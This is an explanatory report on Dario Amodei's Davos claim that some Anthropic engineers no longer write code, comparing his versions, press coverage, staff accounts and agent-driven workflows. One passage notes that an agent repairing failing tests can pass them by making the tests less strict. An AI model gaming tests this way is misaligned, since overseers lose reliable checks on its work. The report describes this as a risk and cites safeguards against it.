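# Anthropic's engineers who say they no longer write code: Amodei's claim at Davos in January 2026 and the evidence for it

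## What did Amodei say at Davos, and what does it claim?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, he said, "I have engineers within Anthropic who say, I don't write any code anymore," according to the Forum's transcript. He then described how they work instead: "I just let the model write the code. I edit it." Several news outlets later left out his next sentence, "I do the things around it."

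The session, "The Day After AGI", was a half-hour conversation that began at 12:30, according to a second transcript, Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and apply knowledge across roughly the same range of tasks as a person. Amodei shared the stage with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired. She first asked whether Amodei stood by a prediction he had made in Paris the year before, that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He said he thought the prediction would not turn out to be far off, and he cited Anthropic's engineers to explain why.

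Amodei argued that a company whose models are good at programming and AI research can use them to develop the next generation sooner than its staff would alone. If the new models are better at both, the generation after that comes sooner still. In this argument, engineers leaving the coding to Claude is a sign that the programming half of this loop is already happening. Amodei guessed that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job, but he listed chips, chip manufacturing and model training time as things that better programming may not speed up. He said the whole process could easily take a few years, though he found it hard to see how it could take longer, and he guessed that it would go faster than people imagine. Hassabis kept to a slower timeline but agreed that coding is among the easier kinds of work to automate, because people can verify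 the output.

The Forum also released the conversation as a podcast. In the introduction, Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the Forum, explains "closing the loop" as a system taking an action, observing the result and adapting what it does next. This loop is much smaller than the one Amodei describes, and it is the one that makes it possible for an engineer to stop writing code.

### What writing code involves

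A coding agent is an AI model that can read and edit files, run commands and tests, and act on the results without a person typing each step. With a chatbot, the person has to copy the suggested code, run it and report any errors back. Anthropic's coding agent is Claude Code, which it released as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code, and the company also sells it. In *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026), the head of Claude Code lists Uber, Netflix and Spotify among its users. A story about Anthropic's engineers no longer writing code is therefore also good publicity for the product.

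A company's production codebase is the shared code that runs its products and systems. To change it, an engineer normally edits a copy and submits the result as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. Someone else then checks the proposal for errors and poor design, a step called code review. If it passes, the engineer or a colleague merges it into the shared code. A script that one person writes for a short experiment may skip all of these steps.

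Writing the code is therefore one step of several. Someone also has to decide what to build, explain it, test the result, read the code, answer the reviewer's objections and see the change through to the merge. An engineer who writes no code could still do all of this. These tasks are the most likely meaning of "the things around it", though Amodei did not say what he meant.

### Taking the statement apart

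Taken literally, Amodei's claim is only that some engineers at Anthropic say they no longer write code, so two such engineers would be enough to make it true. He did not name them or say how many there are, what share of the staff they make up, or whether they work on products, research or internal tools. The type of work matters because code for an experiment can be sloppier than code for a product with paying customers.

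The claim is also second-hand, since Amodei was passing on what engineers had told him. Engineers who volunteer this to the chief executive of a company that sells a coding agent are probably not a fair sample of their colleagues. That calls for caution about how common the practice is, but it gives little reason to doubt that such engineers exist, since some have said the same publicly under their own names.

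The word "edit" is also vague. It could mean changing lines by hand or telling the model what to change. An engineer who rewrites a third of every draft is editing, and so is one who skims the draft and asks for a single fix, though the second does much less work and trusts the model much more.

The wording is a little uncertain. Speech-recognition software produced the Forum's transcript, and the Forum warns that it may contain errors. Some are easy to spot, such as "manufacturer of chips" where Digital Watch has "manufacture". It is harder to tell where Amodei stops quoting the engineers, and the published versions differ. Neither the Forum nor Digital Watch uses quotation marks here, though Digital Watch has a paragraph break just before "I do the things around it." Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, closes the quotation after "anymore", so that Amodei himself seems to be the one who lets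 the model write the code and then edits it. Nolan continues the engineers' words through "I edit it."

Nolan's version is almost certainly right, because when Amodei told the same story on other occasions, the engineers were clearly the ones editing. Those tellings don't show who "I" is in "I do the things around it", which he said only on the panel. But that line comes right after "I edit it", so he is presumably still quoting the engineers.

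### The other tellings

The closest parallel comes from an interview with The Wall Street Journal in Davos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* dates it to the same day, 20 January, and Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026) identifies the interviewer as Emma Tucker, the Journal's editor-in-chief. A machine transcript in Chiang's *Read With Me* preserves the wording, including hesitations. This time Amodei said that engineers and "some engineering leads" had "basically said" to him that they write no code and "just let Opus do the work". Opus was then Anthropic's strongest line of models, and Opus 4.5 had come out two months earlier.

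This version mentions leads, who typically spend a good part of the week planning and reading other people's code. When a lead stops writing code, the job changes less than it would for a junior engineer who used to write code all day. This version also includes the word "some", which the panel version only implied.

Amodei used the same anecdote on the same day to support two claims, one about how fast AI will improve and another about how many careers it may end. With Tucker, he was discussing an economy that might combine fast growth with high unemployment, and he gave the engineers as an example of both. He then cited Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for work other than programming, which he said Anthropic had built in a week and a half almost entirely with Opus. He said that engineers who do only 10% of the work still have a job or can move up a level, but that this will not last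 forever.

A third version of the claim from that day concerns a single engineer. Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg interview in which Amodei said that the lead of Claude Code had not written any code in two months, and instead edited and reviewed what Claude wrote. This version is the easiest to check because it concerns one person and one period. It is also the narrowest, and the head of a coding tool is among the people at the company least likely to code without it.

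Amodei had already made this claim seven weeks before Davos, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) dates to 3 December. TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem* reports that he quoted "internal people" who no longer open an editor, the program in which programmers type, and who let Claude Code write "the first draft". After that, "all I do is edit it." "First draft" suggests a fair amount of later revision, but "all I do" excludes the things around it, so the December engineers seem to have a narrower job than the January ones. This wording is weak evidence, because the remarks were spoken and Amodei was probably paraphrasing conversations from memory each time.

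Amodei put the claim in writing once, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI published six days after the panel, on Monday, 26 January (Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He was more cautious there than on the panel about how much coding engineers hand over to AI, and he praised the engineers more. In the passage that hn-feeds reproduces, he writes that "some of the strongest engineers I've ever met" now hand over "almost all" of their coding to AI, though he doesn't say in that sentence where they work. He also takes the loop argument further than he did on the panel. He writes that code written by AI at Anthropic is already speeding up work on the next models and, in a sentence that Lockwood quotes, that the loop may be only one to two years from the point where the current generation of AI "autonomously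 builds the next".

These five versions span less than eight weeks. Amodei does not say in any of them that most or all of Anthropic's engineers have stopped writing code.

### What the press made of it

On the morning after the panel, the financial news site Benzinga published Haider (2026), *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months*. The headline ends with the words "I Don't Write Any Code Anymore" and mentions no speaker other than Amodei, so he appears to be the one who has stopped coding. Haider also writes that engineers at Anthropic have already stopped writing code manually, without saying "some" engineers. But he gives the quotation more fully than most, including "the things around it", so readers could have corrected the headline from the text. He later misquotes Amodei's forecast as covering "what we do end to end", where the Forum has "what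 SWEs do" (SWE is short for software engineer).

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* also broadens Amodei's claim. It quotes "I have engineers" correctly but paraphrases it as "Engineers at Anthropic", as if all of them had stopped writing code. It also mixes in a line about a "Moore's Law for intelligence" from the Wall Street Journal interview. The newsletter The AI Corner put the heading "Anthropic Engineers Have Stopped Writing Code" above a quotation that begins with "some engineers".

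Fortune published two versions of the claim within a week. Nolan's article of 24 January is careful to say that "some engineers" have stopped writing code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026), published five days later, opens by saying that engineers at Anthropic "are no longer writing the code that powers their products". The rest of the article does not support this opening. Its fourth paragraph goes back to "some engineers", and much further down a company spokesperson estimates that AI writes less than all of Anthropic's code.

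Other changes were smaller. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026), IBTimes UK and Nolan's first article all end the quotation at "I edit it". They omit the last sentence, so the engineers' remaining work appears to be only correcting the model's output. Small and IBTimes UK also describe the panel as an interview with The Economist. Fortune (2026) dropped Amodei's hedges, "might" and "most, maybe all", from the forecast and reported that AI models "would replace the work of all software developers within a year".

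Treating a claim about some engineers as a claim about all of them is the serious error, because the two claims need different evidence. A few honest witnesses are enough to establish that some engineers at Anthropic write no code, but establishing it for the engineers in general requires counting how many write none.

### How many, doing what, and how well

Amodei's literal statement is not enough to support his argument at Davos. It would be true even if a handful of engineers had stopped writing code and the company still produced the same software at the same pace. The loop would then be no faster. Three more things have to be known before the engineers can count as evidence of acceleration.

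One question is how many engineers work this way. The share of code that Claude writes does not answer it, because a few people who submit dozens of Claude-written pull requests a day can raise that share while many of their colleagues still write code themselves.

Another question is what these engineers do instead of writing code. If describing a task and correcting the model's draft takes about as long as writing the code used to, they save little time and have mostly changed their habits. If it takes a tenth as long, the same engineers can attempt far more, or the company can manage with fewer of them.

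Code written by a model doesn't save time if it passes review and then breaks a product. Engineers who no longer write code may also, over time, become less able to tell whether the model's code is good. Amodei's engineers said that they edit what Claude writes, but neither they nor he said how often it needs editing or what happens to the mistakes they miss.

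## Which Anthropic engineers have said this themselves?

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and heads its team, has said since December 2025 that Claude writes all of his code. Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform engineering, said the same of her whole team in October 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic quoted an unnamed employee who had written no code for about five months. Other staff have described handing over much of their coding, some as early as the summer of 2025.

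### The interviews of August 2025

Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were its strongest models. One had started by asking AI tools basic questions about the programming language Rust, and now used Claude Code "for all my coding". Another estimated that their job had shifted "70%+" towards reviewing and revising code and away from writing it. Both were speaking only about their own work, and Anthropic doesn't give their names or jobs.

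Neither of them went as far as the engineers Amodei described, who said they no longer write code. Someone can use Claude Code for all their coding and still type the difficult parts, and someone who is 70% a reviewer may well write new code the rest of the time. One interviewee "basically always" had Claude take the first crack at a coding problem, but may have written some of the code after that.

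Other interviewees still wrote some code by hand. One didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes. Another knew a lot about the team's codebase that Claude didn't, and preferred doing the work to refining a prompt until it covered everything. A third gave Claude throwaway code but kept design problems and anything conceptually difficult. Some liked the work. One was less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was, and another found a day of prompting "not very fun or fulfilling". One engineer occasionally solved a problem by hand to stay sharp, even though Claude could have handled it.

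Better models can remove the reasons for writing code by hand that involve speed, context and difficulty. A few people may still do it for enjoyment or practice, however good Claude becomes.

That autumn, Amodei's public remarks suggested that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that article recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the figure wasn't crazy, but that "most of the work happens in the remaining 10%". The account is secondhand and gives only the gist of what the employee said. If the employee was right, going from 90% to 100% is a much bigger step than it looks.

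### Boris Cherny

Cherny first made a detailed claim in a post from late December 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduces. He said that in the previous thirty days he had landed 259 pull requests containing 497 commits (saved sets of changes), which added 40,000 lines of code and removed 38,000. "Every single line was written by Claude Code + Opus 4.5," he wrote.

That is almost nine pull requests a day, weekends included. The average one added about 150 lines and removed nearly as many, so the code grew by only about 2,000 lines over the month. Much of the work must have replaced or rearranged existing code. That can be valuable, but it means that neither the number of pull requests nor the number of lines added is a good measure of how many new features users got.

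In late January 2026, a few days after Davos, Cherny replied on X to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nolan reports that Cherny wrote that Claude had written all of his code for "two+ months" and added, "I don't even make small edits by hand." He said he had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. Both figures are at least two and a half times his December average, so either he had sped up or those were two busy days.

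The remark about small edits shows that Cherny, at least, edits code by having Claude make the changes. He is very probably one of the people Amodei had in mind at Davos, since he is the lead of Claude Code whom Amodei mentioned to Bloomberg that day.

Cherny has repeated the claim since. According to a transcript published by Versolexis, he said on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast that he had not edited a line of code by hand since November and was shipping 10, 20 or 30 pull requests a day. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* that Cherny told a Fortune conference in June 2026 he had gone "I think, eight months" without coding by hand. He also said there that Claude Code now writes 100% of its own code.

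His team seems to have reached that point after he did. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a talk at QCon San Francisco in 2025, Adam Wolff, another member, described how the team used its own tools to ship 90% of its production code. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan about the same figure in January. If Cherny was at 100% and the codebase as a whole was at 90%, his colleagues must have averaged somewhat less than 90%. Some of the other 10% may have been automatically generated files rather than handwritten code, but the figures suggest that even the Claude Code team was still writing some code by hand that winter.

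Cherny is less reliable when he speaks for the whole company. In January he said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, while the spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%. MindStudio's *Claude Code's Creator Says Anthropic Has Zero Manually Written Code* quotes him as later saying at an Anthropic event that there is "literally no manually written code anywhere in the company anymore". MindStudio misspells his name as "Churnney", so its transcription may not be accurate.

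Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is more cautious. It predicts that people "will stop writing code entirely" once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and says that the two are already roughly equal in quality. The future tense suggests that not everyone at the company had stopped by then.

### The unnamed employee

The same paper quotes an employee who began "leaning hard into Claudifying about a year ago" and said it had been "~5 months since I last wrote any code myself". According to a footnote, the paper's staff quotations come from internal discussions, are used with permission, and reflect individual views as of May 2026. The paper doesn't give the employee's job title, so the speaker could be a researcher, although The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* calls them "one of Anthropic's engineers".

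The employee's dates and Cherny's can be compared:

| Occasion | Speaker | Time without writing code | Implied stopping date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, late December 2025 | Cherny | at least thirty days | late November 2025 or earlier |
| Post, late January 2026 | Cherny | "two+ months" | late November 2025 or earlier |
| Lenny's Podcast | Cherny | "since November" | November 2025 |
| Fortune conference, June 2026 | Cherny | "I think, eight months" | October 2025 |
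| Internal discussion, as of May 2026 | Unnamed employee | "~5 months" | about December 2025 |

Cherny's statements nearly agree on when he stopped writing code. In June he suggested October, but he hedged and was looking back over a longer period, so November is the better estimate. He may have stopped a little before Opus 4.5 came out late that month, since only his December post links a specific period of work to that model.

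Allowing for rounding, the employee stopped writing code between mid-November and mid-January, most likely after Opus 4.5 was released and before Davos. That person could have been among the engineers Amodei quoted on the panel. Two people are too few to show that Opus 4.5 was the reason they stopped, especially since the employee had already been using Claude heavily for about seven months.

Amodei first made the claim at the DealBook Summit on 3 December. By the November estimate, Cherny had then gone without writing code for a few weeks at most. If Cherny was typical, Amodei was describing a habit that was only weeks old, though some of his other sources may have stopped earlier.

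### Statements from the summer of 2026

Several other named staff spoke about their work in mid-2026, and they mostly claimed less. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that the team had been able to "delegate a lot more of the menial implementation to Claude", and that a version of Claude working inside Slack now landed 65% of the team's product pull requests. Neither she nor her colleague Thariq Shihipar claimed to have stopped writing code. Wu said that people still manually review the most critical changes.

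Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram who now works at Anthropic, spoke at the same conference. In *How Anthropic Builds*, Krieger (2026) describes how engineers give Claude a goal and leave it to plan and carry out the work, but argues that people still need to understand the resulting decisions and trade-offs. He doesn't say there whether he or anyone else has stopped writing code.

Eric Burns, an architect at Anthropic who works with customers, said in Grafana Labs' *'Grafana's Big Tent' podcast* (2026) that about a year earlier he had stopped even reading "the actual code" and now worked "at the pattern level". The engineers Amodei described at least edit what Claude writes. But Burns also said that he last wrote production code five years ago, before he joined Anthropic and before coding agents existed. He would count as an engineer who writes no production code, but Claude isn't the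 reason he stopped. The same may be true of some of the "engineering leads" Amodei mentioned to The Wall Street Journal.

### Katelyn Lesse

Lesse made the broadest claim about a particular group of people. She spoke on 20 October 2026 at ObservabilityCON, a conference run by Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that she said Claude writes all of the code for her team's work on building and maintaining its systems, "really all of it" (translated back into English). She gave no starting date. Her engineers still design the systems and verify the results.

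This is more striking because mistakes in this code can break other companies' software. Lesse explains in Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang* that her group runs both the interfaces outside developers use to access Claude and the infrastructure behind Anthropic's own products. Fourteen months earlier, one of the interviewees was giving Claude throwaway code to write and keeping the hard problems.

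According to 杨, Business Insider reported that the team had about 200 staff in the summer of 2026. Taken literally, Lesse's claim means that none of them writes code for the team's systems any more, which would be far more people than the individual statements cover in total. "All" is a fair description of how the team normally works, but the claim probably means somewhat less than that, because the 200 may include managers and others who never wrote much code, and the head of such a group can't know whether somebody fixed a line by hand last week.

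Her team lets agents repair failing tests without a person's involvement, but Anthropic was only considering how to let them change the actual codebase directly, and Lesse said that engineering managers remained very cautious about it. People therefore still decide which code goes in, even if Claude writes all of it.

### Can their word be trusted?

Most of these speakers have a stake in the answer. Cherny runs the product he praises, and Lesse's group runs the service developers use to build on Claude. After Cherny's January post, Futurum Group's *100% AI-Generated Code* objected that he was reporting on his own use of a tool he created. Nolan also notes that people in the industry have reasons to hype their tools. The interviewees of August 2025 had less reason to promote Claude, but their employer knew who they were, and Anthropic warns that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits.

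The unnamed employee's quotation has a different problem, which is that Anthropic chose it for a paper arguing that Claude is speeding up the company's work. Not all the quotations in the paper are flattering, though. One person feels on good days that "nothing I do matters", and on bad days has "no idea what I've been up to anymore". None of the quotations describes still writing code by hand, but that proves little about how many people do, since engineers who still do have little reason to mention it.

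An engineer's stake in Anthropic is a better reason to doubt vague claims than specific ones. Cherny's colleagues can look up the numbers he gave, so they could easily tell if he had invented his total of 259 pull requests. Outsiders can't check that total, and it doesn't show who wrote the code, but colleagues who review his work would probably notice if he were writing much of it himself. Lesse made her claim publicly about a large group of people, each of whom knows whether it is true of them.

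Cherny's job makes his account of his own work easier to believe, but it also makes that account weak evidence of how his colleagues work. Lesse's claim is better evidence that the practice had spread by October 2026, because it concerns a large group outside the Claude Code team. A monthly count of engineers who merged no hand-written code would be better still, and Anthropic could probably produce a rough one, since it already tracks which merged lines Claude wrote.

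## How does an engineer work when the model writes the code?

The engineer tells Claude Code what to achieve, corrects its plan, lets it write and test the code, then reads the result and asks for changes. That was Cherny's routine in January 2026, when Amodei spoke at Davos. Over the following months, Anthropic's engineers began to give Claude much longer jobs, which one agent could divide among many others.

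### One change from start to finish

Anthropic gives "The export button isn't working, please fix it" as an example of a task for someone new to the company. An engineer who gives this task to Claude Code starts by saying which button it is, what it should produce and how to tell when it works again. Claude Code also reads CLAUDE.md, a file where the team keeps standing instructions, such as how to run the tests. According to *How Boris Cherny Uses Claude Code* (2026), Cherny's team adds to this file whenever Claude makes a mistake, so that later sessions can avoid repeating it.

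Problems at this stage come from things that nobody wrote down. For example, everyone on the team may know that large exports go through a separate system, but if it isn't in the request or the file, the agent has to discover it or guess.

A person who knows the subject can get more out of each request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, by users not limited to Anthropic's staff. A typical prompt from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work they were doing. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, among other things, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point expertise scale came with about 9% more actions, or roughly 40% more from bottom to top.

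Claude next searches the code for the button, follows what happens when somebody clicks it, and proposes a fix. In plan mode, it can read files but doesn't change them. The engineer reads the proposal and corrects any mistakes. For instance, Claude may have placed the fault in the button when it is in the server that creates the file. The engineer can correct this in a sentence now, before Claude makes a change that might have to be thrown away.

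In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Wolff argued in his 2025 talk that the bottleneck on the Claude Code team had already moved from writing code to decisions about its design.

Once the plan looks right, the engineer can let Claude edit files without asking for approval each time. Claude makes the change, runs the tests, reads any errors and tries again. Prompts in the study led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

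The agent can get stuck here. Anthropic looked separately at sessions with clear evidence of trouble, such as failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Even for experts, only 15% of these sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, although about 80% ended in at least partial success. A wrong change that passes the tests is harder to notice. This could happen if no test checks whether the exported file opens.

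The engineer then reads the changed lines, tries the button and tells Claude what still needs fixing. A typical session in the study had only about four prompts, so people rarely stepped in between the first request and the end. The risk at this stage is that the engineer skims code that works and looks tidy, and misses, for example, that Claude has duplicated an existing function.

Finally, Claude saves the change and opens a pull request. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude's code is usually well formatted, but small inconsistencies can make it fail continuous integration (CI), the automated system that builds and tests each proposed change. To prevent this, Cherny has a formatting tool run automatically. At Anthropic, another Claude then reads the change before anyone can merge it.

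### Two ways to edit

Amodei's engineers could have edited Claude's code by hand or by telling Claude what to change. Fixing a misspelled label is probably quicker by hand, but when a change affects several files, describing it to Claude is usually easier, and Claude can also rerun the tests afterwards.

In nearly all the detailed accounts from Anthropic, engineers tell the model what to do, and Cherny works this way even for small edits. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its engineers direct and review Claude's work "rather than typing it themselves".

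Some engineers now change the instructions instead of the code. In its July guide to code migrations, which move software from one programming language to another, Anthropic says that when the same mistake appears in many files, the engineer should add a sentence to the agents' rules and have the agents write those files again. On a smaller scale, when Cherny spots a problem in a colleague's pull request, he tells Claude to add a rule to CLAUDE.md, according to *How the Creator of Claude Code Actually Uses Claude Code*.

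Engineers probably still edited some code by hand. Anthropic tracks how often its staff "correct, redirect, or take over mid-task from Claude", and taking over presumably means that the person sometimes finishes the code. The combined rate had fallen steadily for a year by June 2026, but Anthropic didn't publish the rate itself or say what share of these interventions were takeovers.

Another of its figures roughly indicates how much correcting the engineers did around the time of Davos. Anthropic had Claude judge which Claude Code sessions clearly succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% did in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, so only about a quarter did in about November 2025. These are a model's judgments and cover only the hardest group of tasks, but engineers who used Claude for such problems that winter must have had a lot to edit.

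### Cherny's setup

Cherny described how he works in a series of posts on X on 2 January 2026, less than three weeks before Davos. In the first post, reproduced in Robinson's *How the Creator of Claude Code Uses Claude Code*, he calls his setup "surprisingly vanilla" and says he doesn't customise Claude Code much.

He runs many sessions at once. He keeps five open in numbered tabs on his computer and gets a notification when one of them needs an answer. He has another five to ten in a web browser and starts more from his phone each morning. Panaversity's *The Creator's Workflow* puts the total at 15 to 20.

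He starts most sessions in plan mode. InfoQ quotes him as writing that when he wants a pull request, he goes "back and forth with Claude" until he likes its plan. He then lets Claude edit files without asking for permission, and it can usually complete the change in one attempt.

He saves the instructions for jobs he repeats all day as short commands that both he and Claude can use. One of these, /commit-push-pr, saves a change, uploads it and opens a pull request. He wrote that he and Claude used it "dozens of times every day". His commits averaged about 17 a day in December, a little fewer than "dozens".

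He also uses subagents, separate Claude agents that each do one kind of job. One simplifies the code after Claude finishes writing it, and another tests Claude Code from end to end.

Cherny also wants Claude to have a way to check its own work. When he changes the web version of Claude Code, Claude opens a browser, tries out the change and keeps adjusting it until it works and is pleasant to use. *AI Coding Tips from Boris, Creator of Claude Code*, by zhangyuliang1994, quotes his estimate that this feedback makes the result two to three times better. He gave no measurement, and it isn't clear what twice the quality would mean. But someone running 15 sessions can't watch each one for mistakes, so he could hardly work this way if Claude didn't find many of its own.

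He also has little time for each change. If he worked ten hours on the January day when he shipped 27 pull requests, he had about 22 minutes for each, including planning, reading and answering Claude's questions. Some were probably tiny. For the others, he must have relied heavily on Claude's tests and on reviewers.

Cherny presented this as his own way of working and said there was no single correct one. Anthropic teaches a similar method in its online course for organisations that use Claude Code. The engineer uses the plan to divide the work into tasks that affect different files, and gives each task a worktree, a separate working copy of the code. That way, two agents can't overwrite each other's changes. If two tasks affect the same file, one session does them in turn. According to the course, the engineer's job shifts to coordinating agents and eventually to "building and monitoring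 loops". This is advice to customers, so it is only indirect evidence of how Anthropic's own staff work.

### Longer jobs in 2026

Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that with Sonnet 3.7, the model available when Claude Code first came out, she read every permission request "extremely carefully" and often refused. By the summer of 2026, she was saying that Claude could build many features in one attempt with Fable, a newer and stronger model, according to the transcript published by AI Engineer, which ran the conference. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary, she made an exception for infrastructure, the underlying systems that products run on, where getting the details of execution right was still central.

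Agents also began to give each other work. Cherny told the Fortune conference in June that in most Claude Code sessions "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting" (Fortune, 2026). A person could still have started every job, because a single request can start hundreds of sessions, with Claude writing the prompts in most of them.

The rewrite of Bun shows what a person still does in a job of this size. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Claude Code depends on it. Its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, used Claude Code to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust.

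According to Anthropic's migration guide, Sumner first worked out the translation rules in conversation with Claude. He then tested them by having one agent translate three files by the rules and another translate three files as an experienced Rust programmer would. A third agent used the differences to write new rules. The test exposed two serious problems before they could spread to all 1,448 files. After that, agents did most of the translating, reviewing and repairing, while Sumner looked for patterns in the errors and changed the process where necessary.

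The agents produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The new code passed all of Bun's existing tests before the merge, but 19 faults turned up afterwards, which the team has since fixed. One person would have had to read more than 70,000 lines a day to check it all in that time. The guide tells engineers to review the results of the process rather than the code, so "I edit it" no longer describes the job very well at that scale.

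Starting again is also easier for an engineer when a model writes the code. When Krieger moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript, he had agents do the whole migration, changed the rules based on the result, and threw the code away. He did this twice before keeping the third version, which had 165,000 lines. Few engineers would discard two complete versions that their colleagues had spent months writing.

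Small requests also became easier to make. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 according to Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026), lets people give Claude work in Slack, a workplace messaging service. When a colleague complains there about a bug, an engineer can immediately ask Claude to fix it. By that summer, most of the product pull requests on Wu's team came from Claude Tag. Someone still has to explain the problem and check the result, and a short message may leave out details that would have come up while discussing a plan.

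Agents sometimes work without being asked, as when they repair failing tests on Lesse's team. Starting with tests is cautious, because customers never run them. But an agent can make a test pass by making it less strict, and the test may then miss the fault it is meant to catch. In its migration guide, Anthropic guards against this by having other agents check that rewritten tests are as strict as the originals.

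Agents can also keep working on a change after the engineer goes home. On the Claude Code team, one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team says nobody keeps a complete picture of its codebase in their head. This could make an agent's plans harder to correct, because engineers often spot a bad plan by knowing something about the code that the agent missed.

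### Tracing a crash to one setting

Anthropic describes one case in which an engineer handed a whole investigation to Claude. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the programs that train AI models on large groups of computers. The engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the computers.

Claude worked through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time. These settings are values that a program reads from the system it runs on, and they can affect its behavior. Changing several at once could have stopped the crash without showing which one was responsible. The cause was a single obscure debugging flag, a switch meant to help programmers find faults.

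Claude then reproduced the crash reliably, which is good evidence that the flag caused it. It also confirmed a fix. The investigation took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

If those are eight-hour days, Claude was roughly eight to twelve times faster. The estimate is less certain than the two-hour figure because nobody did the same investigation without Claude, and Anthropic doesn't say who made the estimate. Anthropic also chose this case to show what Claude can do with an open-ended problem. About a quarter of sessions on such problems still failed or needed correction in May 2026.

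The engineer had much less to do here than with the export button. Anthropic mentions no plan for the engineer to approve or draft to edit. It says people doing engineering work still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. The engineer did decide to give Claude access to a live system, where a wrong change could have made things worse.

Little of this work was writing code, since the fix may have been a change to one setting. Claude saved time on the search. An engineer who spends a morning this way has written no code, but might not have written any without Claude either.

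### Moving the Messages API to Rust

The crash was hard to explain, but it was easy to tell when it had stopped. By contrast, code for Anthropic's Messages API, which customers' software and the company's own apps use to send requests to Claude, was quick to produce but hard to check.

Anthropic had written its Messages API in Python, which is convenient for programmers but relatively slow to run. Traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and the autumn of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), and a Rust version would need much less computing power per request. Claude wrote a first version of the core request-handling code in about a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that getting it ready for customers took months of testing and human review.

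Work on Bun went faster partly because Sumner already had a large set of tests. Tests cover less of what matters in a live service with many customers. A customer's program may rely on the exact wording of an error message, or on odd behaviour that no engineer thought to test. A new version that behaved more sensibly could break that program.

The engineers therefore used the old version as the standard for the new one. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said at the AI Engineer conference that existing code is sometimes the only complete specification of what a system does. When the Python and Rust versions behaved differently, teams of Claude agents found the cause and fixed it.

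Someone has to decide which differences in output count as faults. Claude may word its answer to the same question differently each time, for example, so two different replies don't prove that the new code is faulty. In October, Lesse described a large move from Python to Rust that was almost certainly this one. Members of her team designed the checks, 杨 reports, while agents built the components, monitored them and did much of the detailed verification.

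Anthropic announced on 25 November 2026 that the migration was complete and that the new version used about 70% less processor time per request. Most of that saving presumably comes from Rust. Engineers writing by hand could have achieved something similar, though a first version would have taken them far longer than a week.

Claude wrote the code, and most of the project's time went into checking it. If the checking took three months, a model that wrote the first version instantly would have shortened the project by only about 7%. Better models could still save a lot of time on projects like this, but mainly by finding and fixing the differences faster.

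## What did Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff find?

In August 2025, five months before Davos, Anthropic's staff still felt they had to check most of Claude's work. In a company survey that month, more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. Yet respondents on average used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that it let them get 50% more done.

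Anthropic published the results on 2 December 2025 as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. The next day, at the DealBook Summit, Amodei described employees who no longer open an editor. Both accounts can be true, but the survey describes much more fully how people at the company worked before Davos.

### The survey, the interviews and the transcripts

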